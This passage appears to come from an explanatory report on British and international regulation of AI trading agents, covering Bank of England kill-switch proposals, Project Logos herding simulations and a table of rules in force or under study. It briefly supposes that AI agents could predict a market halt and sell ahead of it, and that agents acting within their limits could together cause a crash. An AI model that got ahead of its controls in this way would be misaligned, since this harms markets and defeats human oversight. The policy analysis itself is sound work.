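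In her speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly put the idea in its headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), but Breeden raised it as one of several questions to explore through simulations.

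Some of those simulations have started. In April 2026 the Bank told parliament's Treasury Committee that it was testing for herding, and rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its Project Logos, run with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, has LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers can vary the agents' design to see what makes them herd, which no one can do with real funds. The results may depend on how the researchers word the agents' instructions, as the results from the simulated mutual fund did.

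| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| American and European circuit breakers | In force |
| American limits on orders and capital | In force since 2011 |
| European testing and kill-function duties | In force since 2018 |
| British incident reporting for serious AI failures and near misses | Announced by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |
| 12 practices for responsible use of AI from the Financial Stability Board, an international body | Guidance without legal force |
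| British framework for identifying customers' agents and what they may do | Planned |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Under study |
| Public goals in agents' objectives | Under study |

A market-wide kill switch for AI would be harder to design than an ordinary halt. Regulators would have to decide which programs count as AI, which is difficult because AI is often only a small forecasting module in a larger system. Stopping only AI agents would also stop those that were buying. A switch that stopped everyone would be a circuit breaker with a different trigger, and agents that could predict the halt might sell before it.

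### The case for the existing rules

A limit on order size works the same way whether a clerk, a fixed rule or a language model produced the order, which is the best reason not to write special rules for AI. Legal 500 reports that the FCA is not asking for new powers over AI for now, and that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers. Knight's case supports his view, because the firm had not followed a suitable rule that already existed.

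Existing principles also make it clear who is responsible. Hall's (2024) speech *Monsters in the deep?* considered how firms' use of AI in trading could endanger financial stability. He argued that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, according to Global Trading's piece of the same name. A manager who chooses a complex program over a simpler one is then responsible for any harm that the simpler one would have avoided. Hall was giving his personal view, but this principle would discourage firms from using agents they do not understand, without requiring a regulator to define AI.

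Breeden doubts that this will be enough. She said current rules were not written for autonomous agents, and it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything the agents do. Her doubt is most convincing where no single firm is at fault. A manager can answer for his own program's orders, but if 20 programs cause a crash while staying within their limits, it is unclear what any of the managers should have done differently. Near-miss reports may not reveal the danger either, because a firm can report only what it notices, and each firm would have noticed just a small, successful sale.
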